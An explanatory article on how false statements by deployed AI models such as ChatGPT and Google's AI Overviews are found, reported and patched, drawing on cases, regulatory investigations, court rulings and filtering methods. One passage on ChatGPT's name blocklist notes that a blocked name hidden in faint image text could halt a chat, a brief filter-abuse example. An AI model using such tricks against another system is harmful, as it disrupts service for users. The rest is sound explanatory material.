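# Correction by publicity: how errors in deployed AI models get fixed

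## What it means to correct a deployed model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly computing which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. A model is deployed once people outside the company can use it. Deployed models produce false statements about people, businesses, medicine and the news. One of these errors becomes a publicised error when the press, a viral post, a published audit or a fact-check describes it. The company sometimes responds with an incident-driven fix, a change it makes because someone reported that particular error. A fix aimed only at the reported error is a patch, whatever technique the company uses. "Correction by publicity" describes this process but is not an established term.

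In July 2026 an AI Overview stated that Anna Mae's Bakery and Restaurant in Millbank, Ontario, would close on July 31, though it had no plans to close. CTV News reported that a bakery called Anna Mae's in Illinois had just announced it was closing, and the summary had attached that announcement to the wrong business. The Ontario restaurant's owner, Amanda Herrfort, campaigned online against the rumour and typed a complaint into Google's AI, which generated an apology and a promise to fix the problem. Soon afterwards the search results appeared to be correct.

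It is hard to tell what changed. The apology is weak evidence, since a chatbot can generate one whether or not anybody at the company sees the complaint, and PPC Land (2026) noted that the exchange came with no ticket number and no route of appeal. Google told reporters that issues can arise from "an absence of high quality information on the web" and that it uses such examples to improve the summaries broadly, but it did not explain what it had done about this one. Google may have switched the summary off for that search, or a new search may have picked up Herrfort's denials. The summary may also have come out differently the second time, because text generation usually involves some chance. Nobody in Millbank could tell these explanations apart, but they have different consequences for the next business with a namesake. That same month, an AI Overview also described an open bookshop in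 Willoughby, Ohio, as permanently closed, as Weitzenkamp (2026) reported.

### The path of a question

Suppose someone asks an AI system with web search whether Anna Mae's in Millbank is closing. Companies build these systems differently and keep many details secret, but the question typically passes through five stages.

A user's question first passes through an input filter, software that inspects it before the model receives it. The filter often uses a classifier, a smaller model that sorts texts into categories. It can block the question, pass it on, or add something to it. Anthropic's *System Prompts*, an archive of the instructions the company gives its Claude models, mentions reminders that Anthropic may send to the model when a user's message triggers a classifier. In a search engine, a comparable check can determine whether an AI summary appears. An input filter seldom causes a false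 statement, but it can prevent one. After Google's summaries recommended glue as a pizza ingredient in 2024, reporters at Fortune (2024) tried various searches about pizza, cheese and glue and got no AI summary, possibly because Google had intervened.

An operator can also correct a model through the system prompt, the text placed before every conversation to instruct it. The prompt mostly governs tone and conduct, but it can also include facts. In its prompts from early 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to recommend a different eating-disorder helpline from the one it might otherwise name, because the old line no longer exists. Such a correction can itself go out of date, and it works only where the operator has put it, so the same model can answer correctly in one product and wrongly in another. Updates to the prompts for Anthropic's own apps do not reach customers who connect to Claude through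 its programming interface, according to a newer version of the company's *System prompts* page, and chats with web search switched on use other versions that the company does not publish.

The third stage is retrieval, in which the system fetches documents, often by web search, and gives them to the model before it answers. Some part of the system has to decide whether to search. A false answer can start with that decision, or with a search that returns a false page or a true page about somebody else. A correction can change the page, its ranking, or the rule that triggers the search. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, Anthropic tested that trigger using more than 200 election prompts with three variations of each.

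The instructions, the documents and the question then go into the model itself, which computes an answer from them using its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The answer can be false because the weights favour a false claim or because the model combines true documents badly. Correcting this stage means changing the weights, either by editing them directly or by training the model further.

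Finally, an output filter may inspect the draft and withhold it. This can keep a false sentence from reaching the user, but it doesn't change anything that produced the sentence.

### Five kinds of error

A wrong answer can come from a missing or outdated fact, a learned falsehood, a bad retrieved source or a reasoning failure, and a fix for one of these may not work for another.

Some errors start with a missing fact. In August 2024 a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT about himself and got a fabricated story in which he had murdered two of his children and gone to prison for 21 years. According to *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement by noyb, the privacy group that took up his case, ChatGPT got his home town and the number and gender of his children right, but it made up the rest. He also entered his brother's name that day, and noyb told the BBC that ChatGPT produced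 "multiple different stories that were all incorrect" (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*).

That variety matters for repair because a model that fills a gap with a new invention each time has no false belief to overwrite. A model's false belief is a false claim that its answers consistently contain or depend on across different wordings; the term implies nothing about an inner life. Repairing a gap requires supplying the fact, or training or instructing the model to answer "I don't know." AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* describes a case in which Google's AI seems to have filled a similar gap. People looking for the non-emergency police line in Salem, Oregon, got the private number of AI researcher Melanie Mitchell's husband, which appeared nowhere else on the internet.

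ChatGPT later began to search the web when users asked about people, and it stopped repeating the accusation against Holmen. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said web search made such claims "less likely", according to Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*. The group noyb considered this insufficient because the false material might still be in the model. According to noyb, OpenAI had responded to the group's earlier complaint over a public figure's date of birth by saying it could block the data on certain prompts but could not correct it.

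An operator can also supply a missing fact before anyone complains. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a notice in Claude Opus 5's system prompt about a suspension of access to two other Anthropic models that June. According to the notice, these events happened after Claude's training data ended, so its information about them comes "only from this notice".

An outdated fact was true when the training text appeared, but the world has changed since the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data stops. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, a journalist at *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it and got the reply "That didn't happen." The version he used had a cutoff in September 2024. Two days after the raid, researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked the same question and got the right answer because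 ChatGPT searched the web. In CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), they argued that OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model so quickly, so old weights alone could not explain the error. They attributed it to the decision whether to search. Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, noted that Claude and Google had not made the same mistake.

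Anthropic's handling of one outdated fact shows two remedies in succession, first a line in the system prompt and then newer training data. The February 2026 system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 included a line saying that Donald Trump was the current president. The April prompt for Opus 4.7 has no such line. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, explains that without the line the older model would deny that Trump was president, because of its cutoff and because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won in 2020. The newer model had later training data and no longer needed the line. This reading is plausible, but the prompts complicate it. Anthropic put the reliable cutoff of Opus 4.6 at the end of May 2025, four months after the inauguration, and its January 2026 prompt for Opus 4.5, which had the same cutoff, lacks the line. If Willison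 is right, the fact was probably in the training data but older text outweighed it.

A learned falsehood is a claim that was never true but that the model picked up from its training text. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that models inherit both the "staleness" and the "errors" of the text they learn from. A model trained on thousands of pages that repeat the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains may repeat it however the question is worded. This is the clearest case of a false belief, and the one where changing the weights is the most natural repair. A web search can mask the error, but the claim may return whenever the system does not search.

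A bad retrieved source can cause a system to give a wrong answer even when its weights contain nothing wrong on the subject. Fortune (2024) found that the glue advice seems to have come almost word for word from an eleven-year-old Reddit joke. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) describes a more elaborate source, a real Texas company's fictional website, which claimed more than 850 employees and oil terminals around the world. It also describes a feedback loop between that site and unreliable answers from Google. The remedy is to remove the source, rank it lower or teach the system to distrust it. Publicity can make these errors worse. After the glue story spread, Google's summary gave the same advice again and cited a news article about the original error.

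The last kind is a reasoning failure, in which the sources are right and the answer is wrong. Asked which US presidents had attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Google's AI answered that Andrew Jackson, who died in 1845, had graduated in 2005. The university's page listed alumni who shared presidents' names. The Millbank error looks similar. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, uses the term entity conflation for true facts that become a false answer in this way. Google's explanation, a shortage of good information on the web, fits the Millbank case poorly, because the restaurant's own site and the Illinois announcement were both correct. A page stating that the two businesses are unrelated might have helped, but few owners would think to publish one in advance.

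### Why there is no record to overwrite

If a customer database holds a wrong telephone number, a clerk can correct the entry, and every later query returns the new number. A model's weights have no such entry. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to billions of numbers so that the model gets better at predicting its training text. The effect of a single fact is spread over many of those numbers, which also help produce answers about other things.

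A model doesn't seem to store each fact in a single place, even a spread-out one. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found that different parts of the weights supported the same fact in the models they examined, depending on whether the task was an open question, a multiple-choice question or a statement to verify. In a database, by contrast, every query draws on the same source. They warn that an edit aimed at one format may leave the others intact. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) traced the recall of facts such as Angela Merkel's mother tongue through the model's layers, the successive steps of its computation. Recall took several layers, often not neighbouring ones, and most facts had at least one backup route to the same answer.

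Storage is partly localized, however. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found single neurons, the small units inside a layer, that act as access points to facts about a particular person or place. When they suppressed the neuron for Barack Obama, the model lost much of its ability to recall facts about him but kept its facts about Trump. The evidence was clearest in one model and weaker in the others. Such a neuron would be useful to an editor, but the Obama neuron gives access to many facts about him at once, so one could not replace a single wrong date there.

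Removing a false claim from a model is as uncertain as replacing it. A fact can leave traces in the weights even after the model stops giving it in answers, according to *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), so the disappearance of a false answer does not prove that the information behind it is gone.

### Efficacy, generalisation and locality

Nobody can simply read a fact off a model's weights, so developers judge a correction by asking the model questions before and after. Researchers who study knowledge editing (changing a specific fact a model states without retraining the whole model) have named what they look for, and their terms are useful for every other kind of fix too.

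Piotr Lenz has succeeded Ruth Amadi as chief executive of Halvorsen Lines, a hypothetical shipping company. Amadi studied in Leeds and Lenz in Gdańsk. A model still names Amadi as chief executive, and the developer fixes it using only the question in the first row.

| Question | Right result after the fix | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the chief executive of Halvorsen Lines? | Lenz | Efficacy |
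| Who runs Halvorsen Lines these days? | Lenz | Generalisation, to a rewording |
| In which city did the head of Halvorsen Lines study? | Gdańsk | Generalisation, to a consequence |
| Who is the chief executive of Corrigan Foods? | The same answer as before | Locality |

Gu and colleagues write the definitions in terms of a model *f* with old weights θ and new weights θ′, and an edit consisting of a question *x* and a desired answer *y*. Efficacy requires that *f* with weights θ′ returns *y* for *x*. Generalisation requires that it also returns *y* for any rewording *x′* of *x*. Locality, which they call specificity, requires that *f* gives the same answer to an unrelated question *u* with θ′ as it gave with θ.

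Their generalisation covers only rewordings and similar questions. In the wider sense, it also covers consequences and related cases that the developer did not use to make the fix. A model can pass the narrow test but fail the wider one if it names Lenz in every phrasing but still says that the head of the company went to university in Leeds. Locality compares the model's answers with those it gave before the edit, not with the truth, so by this measure a model that was wrong about Corrigan Foods should stay wrong. Some questions are closely related to the edit but should keep their old answers. When asked who ran Halvorsen Lines before Lenz, the model should still answer Amadi, which it could not do after a crude fix that erased her name everywhere.

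### The available fixes

The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates for the change itself and exclude the time a company takes to notice an error and decide to act.

| What changes | Typical speed | Who can make the change |
|---|---|---|
| Input or output filter: the system blocks the question or the answer | Minutes to days | The company that runs the product |
| System prompt: an instruction or a fact before every conversation | Hours to days | The operator of that product; each business customer for its own |
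| Retrieval: source pages, their ranking, or the decision to search | Hours to days, longer if a page must first change | Website owners for their pages; the search or AI company for the rest |
| Weights, by knowledge editing | Minutes to hours, plus testing | Whoever holds the weights |
| Weights, by fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of texts) | Days to weeks | Whoever holds the weights; customers, where the developer offers it |
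| Weights, by training a new model | Months | The developer |

Anthropic's archive shows that the company rewrote the system prompt of Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026, eight weeks after the first version, without releasing a new model. New training data takes longer to reach the public. The gap between the reliable cutoff and the first published prompt was about two and a half months for Opus 4.7 and about eight months for Opus 4.6. A fact that emerges just after a cutoff can't be added to the training data until the next model. For retrieval, PPC Land reports that a site's content disappears from Google's AI features within one to two days after its owner uses Google's control to opt out.

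That control shows how few of the options in the table are available to someone harmed by an error. It removes what a site contributes to Google's summaries, but Herrfort's problem was a sentence about her business that Google's system had generated from someone else's news. The only part of the system she could edit directly was her own website, which was already correct.

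## How an error reaches the developer and gets chosen for repair

Amanda Herrfort campaigned in public and typed a complaint into the product. Anyone can use these channels, and neither obliged Google to answer her. Some other channels do oblige a developer to answer, but they require more evidence, and usually only the person or company harmed can use them.

| Channel | Who can use it | Evidence | What the developer must do |
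|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback button | Any user | The answer on the screen | Nothing |
| Internal testing | The developer's staff and contractors | Test questions with known answers | Nothing, as far as outsiders are concerned |
| Press enquiry | Journalists | A copy of the answer and grounds for thinking it false | Nothing, though the article may mention a refusal to comment |
| Viral post | Anyone | Usually a screenshot | Nothing |
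| Outside audit | Researchers, campaigners, regulators | Many questions and a documented method | Nothing, unless a regulator with legal powers runs the audit |
| Researcher's report | Anyone who can document a flaw | Steps that reproduce it | Whatever the company's own policy promises |
| Data-protection request | The person concerned, or a representative | Proof of identity and of the false statement | In the EU, respond, normally within a month |
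| Defamation suit | The person or company harmed | Proof of the statement and, depending on the country, of falsity, fault or loss | Defend the suit and obey any order |

### Reports that need no answer

Most chatbots have a thumbs-down button beside each answer. People press it only if they recognise that an answer is wrong, and a stranger who read the false claim that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had murdered his children would have had no reason to press it. Developers can also use the ratings in bulk as training data without anyone checking individual claims. They mostly don't disclose how they sort the ratings, so a user can't tell whether pressing the button did anything.

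Developers can also find errors themselves by asking a model questions whose answers they know. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) summarises what four Canadian privacy regulators found when they examined how OpenAI did this. OpenAI had tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the inquiry began, on subjects such as mathematics and history, but it had not assessed how accurate they generally were about individual people. The tests it introduced for GPT-5 include factual questions about people and short biographies of notable figures. Tests like these would probably have missed Holmen, who was not a notable figure. The regulators concluded that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without establishing how accurate it was about individuals, and had corrected systemic problems as they came to light. That approach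 leaves users, journalists and complainants to discover many of the errors.

A press enquiry is harder to ignore than a report made through a feedback button because it comes with a deadline. A journalist usually sends the company a copy of the answer and asks for comment before publication. The company may say little about the repair, as Google did over the Millbank restaurant. It may also fix the answer before the article appears, so that readers who try the same question find nothing wrong. A viral post comes without warning, and its evidence is often weaker because a screenshot is easy to fake and may leave out an earlier instruction that led the model to the false answer.

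Press coverage can also put an error on a public register. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, records Holmen's case in its monitor of AI incidents under the title *ChatGPT Generates Defamatory Falsehoods Leading to GDPR Violations* (2025). The monitor classed it as an incident rather than a hazard because the harm had already happened. The entry is based on news articles, so an error that no newspaper covered would have little chance of getting in. The OECD also cannot order a repair.

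Outside auditors test a system on many inputs using a fixed method, so they can estimate how often errors occur and whom they affect. Researchers did this with commercial face-analysis software in 2018. The Canadian regulators also had legal authority when they audited ChatGPT. Their staff tested it in a laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024 and interviewed OpenAI employees, to whom few outside researchers have access.

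### How OpenAI handles a correction request

Triage means sorting incoming reports and deciding which to act on first. The regulators' full report, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), describes how OpenAI says it triages requests to correct personal information.

The person applies through OpenAI's privacy portal or by email. OpenAI first checks that the information relates to that person, then tries to get the model to repeat it. To do this, it asks for links to the chats, any web addresses the chats refer to, and enough detail to establish that the claim is false. If the model repeats the claim, OpenAI assesses the case individually, considering among other things whether the person is a public figure and whether other people share the name.

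When OpenAI confirms an error about a person, it may try to correct it by fine-tuning the model. If it can't, it adds the person's verified details, such as their name, to a blocklist, and filters stop ChatGPT from displaying those details or answering questions about them. OpenAI has since added two narrower remedies. It can nudge the model to search the web when someone asks about the person, and for a public figure it can block one disputed detail while leaving the accurate ones available.

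A justified complaint can fail at any of these steps. OpenAI does not correct or block information unless it can verify that the information relates to the person asking, and it gave the regulators no evidence of how often it can do so. An error is hard to reproduce when the model invents a different story each time, as it did with Holmen. The victim may not have the chat if someone else, such as a neighbour or a customer, saw the false answer.

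The regulators' description of correction requests covers only people asking about themselves. It includes no severity scale or repair deadline and doesn't identify the team that takes over a confirmed error, all of which software companies commonly record for an ordinary bug. OpenAI's process for handling errors reported in a newspaper or a viral post is not public, and may well be quicker.

The regulators found that OpenAI had not given people a way to correct what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced about them. The federal commissioner accepted, however, that web search, blocking and the other new measures now provide an adequate mechanism. That conclusion depends heavily on OpenAI's own description, since the investigators had not assessed any later model. The report came out in May 2026, three years after the original complaint of April 2023, and OpenAI had retired both models by then. The federal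 commissioner can only make recommendations, but OpenAI agreed to send quarterly progress reports and to tell people who export their data how to challenge its accuracy.

### The noyb complaints

European law gives a private person stronger rights, at least on paper. Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which also applies in Norway, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Under Article 16, the right to rectification, individuals can require an organisation to correct inaccurate data about them. If it refuses, they can complain to a national data-protection authority.

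They can also have a group complain for them, which is how noyb became involved. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which settles disputes between national authorities, published a decision that helps such groups. According to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints*, a Belgian authority had dismissed a complaint about cookie banners because noyb, rather than the individual, was driving it. The board overturned the dismissal.

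noyb's first complaint against OpenAI, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned the date of birth that OpenAI had said it could block but not correct. The public figure was Max Schrems, noyb's founder (Fortune, 2024). noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, records the steps that followed. In May the Austrian authority attempted conciliation and warned that if it failed, the case would go to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment. In June OpenAI answered Schrems's request for his data, but noyb considered the answer incomplete. In September the Austrian authority decided that it did not have sole jurisdiction. In January 2025, almost nine months after the complaint, Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed it to a complaint-handling unit. The case was still pending around December 2025.

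Holmen's complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, asks for more. According to noyb, it seeks an order for OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to eliminate inaccurate results, and it suggests a fine. The Irish commission has taken the lead on this complaint too. The noyb case page still listed it as pending in late 2026, and the last event on the page is an update from the Irish commission in June 2025.

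The main legal disagreement is over what has to be accurate. If the duty of accuracy covers only what ChatGPT tells people, a block or a web search might satisfy it. But noyb argues that the GDPR applies equally to data inside the system, and that only retraining the entire model could assure Holmen that the false material was gone. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it cannot isolate and remove what a model learned from any one piece of data. Still, noyb's argument fits Holmen's case poorly, because ChatGPT probably invented the murders while answering, and a retrained model could do the same.

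A complaint that the Irish commission has already closed suggests what a complainant can expect. A Dutch resident asked OpenAI in June 2023 for a copy of all personal data about them used in training, and complained to the Dutch authority that October. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) reports OpenAI's answer that it had no index for finding everything about a given person in its training data. The company could search for a specific identifier, and it found no instance of the complainant's email address. It promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs. The complainant told OpenAI that they remained dissatisfied, but did not reply when the commission later asked whether they accepted the outcome, so the commission treated the complaint as withdrawn. The process took nineteen months.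 Nobody in this case alleged a false statement, but without an index, someone who did would be unable to check whether the false claim came from the training data.

Fines have not forced a correction either. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, and Chiara (2025) lists the duty of accuracy among the provisions it found OpenAI had breached. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the authority also ordered a six-month public awareness campaign on radio and television, in print and online. Such a campaign warns people about errors but doesn't repair them. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* reported that the Court of Rome annulled the decision on March 18, 2026.

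The EU has adopted rules to speed up cross-border complaints. Based on the dates in Gibson Dunn (2026), the rules should apply from about April 2027, too late to affect the first years of either noyb case.

### What a court can order

The GDPR protects living people, so a restaurant or a publisher has to rely on other laws. Two publishing companies in Munich sued Google over its AI Overviews and won. The judgment, LG München I (2026), records their complaint from the first letter to the change in Google's answer.

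In January 2026 Google's autocomplete was suggesting *Betrugsmasche* ("scam") to people who searched for Verlagshaus24, an online shop run by one of the publishers. The AI Overview for that search described the shop as a scam and listed subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent name changes. It had confused the publishers with unrelated businesses, much as another summary later confused the two bakeries called Anna Mae's. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about a different company, which did not mention the publishers.

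The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google by letter and email on February 2. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, and pointed them to a web form. The lawyers submitted the complaint again. A search on February 10 still brought up much the same text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. At some point the summary changed to warn readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. Google told the court that the matter was no longer urgent because a revision "through machine learning" had removed the old text.

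The court granted a preliminary injunction on May 28 that prohibited Google from repeating eight claims about one publisher and seven about the other, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google had argued that it was only displaying other people's information. The judges disagreed, because the summary made statements that none of the linked pages contained. They did not decide whether Google has to check a summary before anyone complains, but the publishers had complained twice. Google could have found the error by comparing its summary with the pages it cited, without contacting the people who wrote them.

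So a court can compel a company to stop making a false statement. But the Munich order does not prescribe a method, and Google could comply by switching off the summary, filtering it or changing what it retrieves. The order also covers only the claims as they appeared in two summaries, so it does not protect the next business that Google's system confuses with a namesake. It may not last, because Google said it would appeal, and Connor, reporting for the German broadcaster DW, noted that the ruling was not yet final. No appeal decision appears to have followed by early December. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes liability for such answers as an open debate, in which a Berlin court gave a decision days after Munich.

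An American case shows how hard it can be for a business to learn of an error. Late in 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. According to the company's complaint, former customers said they had read in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued it. Wolf River sued Google for defamation in March 2025, in one of at least six American suits over AI-generated statements in two years, as PPC Land reported. The status of the case in late 2026 is unclear. American courts usually award money in defamation cases and are reluctant to forbid speech in advance, so even if Wolf River wins, the choice of repair might be left to Google. But Wolf River has the cancelled contracts as evidence of a loss, which Holmen would struggle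 to show.

### Reporting a falsehood like a software flaw

People who find security holes in software have a better-organised way to report them. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the hole privately, the company confirms receipt and investigates, and the two sides agree on a publication date, often about ninety days later. The flaw gets a number in a public catalogue, so that everyone who uses the software can refer to the same problem, and a standard severity score. Some companies pay finders through a bug bounty, and many promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued for third-party flaw disclosure in AI.

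For false statements, the benefits of a disclosure scheme are mostly administrative. It could supply the ticket number that Herrfort never got, a named recipient and a date by which to expect an answer. It could also help other developers, because several companies train their models on much the same web pages, and a falsehood that one model has learned may well turn up in another. A shared catalogue would spare the victim from complaining to each company separately. Bug bounties do less for someone in Herrfort's position, since companies have traditionally limited them to security holes.

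Such a scheme would have to allow for false statements being harder to reproduce than software bugs. A security flaw normally works every time on a given version of a program, but the two searches for Verlagshaus24, six days apart, produced different accusations. A useful report would therefore have to include how often the claim appeared (for example, in seven of twenty attempts), the exact wording of the question, the date, the product and whether web search was on. After a repair, the developer would need to repeat the question the same number of times, because one correct answer is weak evidence that the error is fixed.

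Anyone can confirm that a program crashes by running the test that crashes it, but people may disagree about whether an AI model's claim is an error. In Munich, Google denied that the publishers had shown the claims to be untrue, and pointed to bad reviews that mentioned unfulfilled subscriptions and poor customer service. A developer can't accept every complaint without letting businesses delete fair criticism, but demanding full proof would leave people like Holmen trying to document that they had never committed a crime.

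Researchers keep a security hole secret because criminals could use it, but the reasons for secrecy are different for AI errors. Readers of a false medical claim benefit from an immediate warning, whereas publishing a false accusation against a private person spreads it. News archives now permanently link Holmen's name with a murder story, even if every article calls the story false. A disclosure scheme for AI errors would need a confidential option for cases like his and a fast public one for false answers that people may act on.

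### Choosing which errors to repair

The usual argument for ranking errors by reach and harm is that engineers have limited time and must test every repair, because a change can damage unrelated answers. A wrong drug dose that a million people might read should be fixed before a wrong opening time that ten people will read. Google's response to the Munich ruling reflects this concern with reach. According to Connor, the company told reporters that it invests in its summaries so that "the vast majority of answers provide accurate information". Google could meet that goal while the summary about a small publisher stayed wrong for weeks.

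OpenAI told Canadian regulators that it may refuse to remove information about a public figure because it balances privacy against the public's access to information. It generally identifies public figures by whether they have a Wikipedia page. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada did not obtain enough evidence to evaluate whether this process was effective or appropriate.

A serious error that few people see can rank below a minor one that many people see. Suppose a developer scores each error by multiplying the number of readers by the harm to the victim per reader. A false accusation of murder that five people see, at 1,000 points each, scores 5,000. A celebrity's wrong birthday that a million people see, at a hundredth of a point each, scores 10,000 and gets repaired first. The developer could avoid this by treating some kinds of error as urgent, as hospitals do with some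 symptoms, however few people see them.

The company would still have to find out about the harm. It can count how often people ask a question, but Google's records would not have shown why Wolf River's customers were cancelling. A news story can provide that evidence, and it also raises the count because readers try the question themselves. An equally damaging error that nobody reports brings the company neither the evidence nor the extra queries.

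## Blocked queries, filters and system-prompt instructions

The fastest repairs don't change the model's weights. A company can block a question or an answer, or add text to the system prompt so that the model replies differently. Either change can reach every user of a product within hours, and the company can reverse it just as quickly. Any error in the weights remains, so what users see depends on how well the block or instruction fits the questions they ask.

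### From word lists to classifiers

Companies were blocking embarrassing outputs years before ChatGPT. In June 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos, which sorts users' pictures by what they show, had labelled photographs of him and a friend, who are both Black, as gorillas. Google apologised and removed the label. *Wired* tested the service in January 2018 with some 40,000 images. Searches for pandas and poodles worked, but searches for "gorilla", "chimp" and "monkey" returned nothing, and Google confirmed that it had blocked those words. In 2023 *The New York Times* still could not find gorillas in the service. The block stopped the offensive label, but it also hid users' real gorilla pictures and did not improve the software's ability to tell people from apes.

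ChatGPT had a similar list of people's names. In late 2024 users noticed that it broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer. They soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted criminal, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor against whom it had invented a sexual-harassment allegation. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and lifted that block.

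Since the replies stopped mid-sentence, an output filter was probably scanning the text for exact names. Such a filter can't distinguish between people with the same name, so a block meant to protect the mayor Brian Hood also stopped ChatGPT from discussing any other Brian Hood, including a pupil on a teacher's class list. The filter was also open to abuse, since the prompt engineer Riley Goodside showed that a blocked name in faint lettering inside an image could halt a chat. OpenAI still uses such blocks when fine-tuning fails.

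The simplest kind of block is an exact-match list. The software typically puts a question into lower case, strips the punctuation and checks whether the result is on the list. Because the wording has to be identical, this method rarely blocks a question by accident, but it misses almost every rewording. A developer can loosen the rule, for example by blocking any question that contains both "liver" and "range". That would catch "normal range liver test", but it would also catch "What range of foods is good for the liver?" and would still miss a question that used "LFT" (liver function test) instead of "liver".

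A classifier can recognise rewordings that share no words with the original. In one common design, a model turns each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and questions with similar meanings get similar lists. The software scores how similar a new question is to the reported one, and blocks it if the score is at or above a threshold *τ*. Lowering *τ* blocks more rewordings but also more innocent questions. No value of *τ* can block every harmful question and allow every innocent one unless all the harmful questions score higher than all the innocent ones.

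Innocent questions usually far outnumber harmful ones, which makes the choice harder. Suppose a search engine receives a million health questions a day, and 1,000 of them would produce a misleading summary about liver tests. The rates below are hypothetical, but the arithmetic applies to any rare error.

| Filter | Misleading summaries blocked | Misleading summaries missed | Harmless questions blocked |
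|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match on two popular wordings | 200 | 800 | 0 |
| Classifier with a high threshold (catches 70%, wrongly blocks 0.1%) | 700 | 300 | 999 |
| Classifier with a low threshold (catches 95%, wrongly blocks 1%) | 950 | 50 | 9,990 |

With the low threshold, the filter blocks only one in a hundred harmless questions, but that is still more than ten for each misleading summary it stops. Whether this is acceptable depends on what people get instead. A search engine that withholds a summary still shows its ordinary links, so a wrongly blocked user loses little, but when a chatbot refuses, it often has nothing else to offer.

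Matching software can also fail for reasons unrelated to meaning. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes a fault in InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews and stores prepared answers to likely questions. It matched "should i walk or drive" to "tell me about yourself" with a similarity of 0.95, because both phrases have 22 characters and a coding error made it miscalculate the similarity of phrases of equal length. Jo raised the threshold for a match from 0.70 to 0.85, but that alone would not have prevented this match, which scored above the new threshold because of the coding error.

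### The liver-test searches

The best-documented recent block concerns health information in Google's AI Overviews, the subject of a Guardian investigation published in January 2026. One of its examples was the search "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". According to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026), the newspaper found that the summary gave "masses of numbers, little context" and made no allowance for a patient's nationality, sex, ethnicity or age. Someone with liver disease could compare a result with those numbers, conclude that it was normal and put off seeing a doctor.

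On Sunday, January 11, the Guardian reported that Google had removed the summary for that search and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". The newspaper tried two rewordings, "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", and both still produced AI summaries. TechCrunch tried the rewordings several hours after the story appeared and got no summaries, according to TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026). On Tuesday, Gizmodo checked the two original searches and found short excerpts from ordinary search results in place of the summaries.

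The first removal looks like an exact-match block, or something close to it. A reasonably good classifier for questions about normal liver results should have caught "lft reference range", but a rule based on wording would have missed it, because the only whole word it shares with either blocked search is "range". Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reached much the same conclusion, that Google had acted only on specific flagged phrases, not on health searches in general.

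It is less clear why the summaries for the rewordings disappeared. Google may have replaced its list with a broader rule, or somebody may have read the Guardian's article and added two more phrases to the list. Summaries also don't appear for every search every time, so chance could have played a part. TechCrunch's test can't distinguish between these explanations because it used wordings the Guardian had already printed. A better test would have used an unpublished rewording, such as "are my liver numbers ok", and a similar question about kidneys.

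People could also get around the block with another click, because Google continued to offer AI Mode, its chatbot-style version of search, for the same queries. TechBriefly does not report what AI Mode answered, so it may have given the missing context. In several cases, the top search result was now the Guardian's article about the removal, so a person looking for a normal range would first learn that Google had withdrawn its answer.

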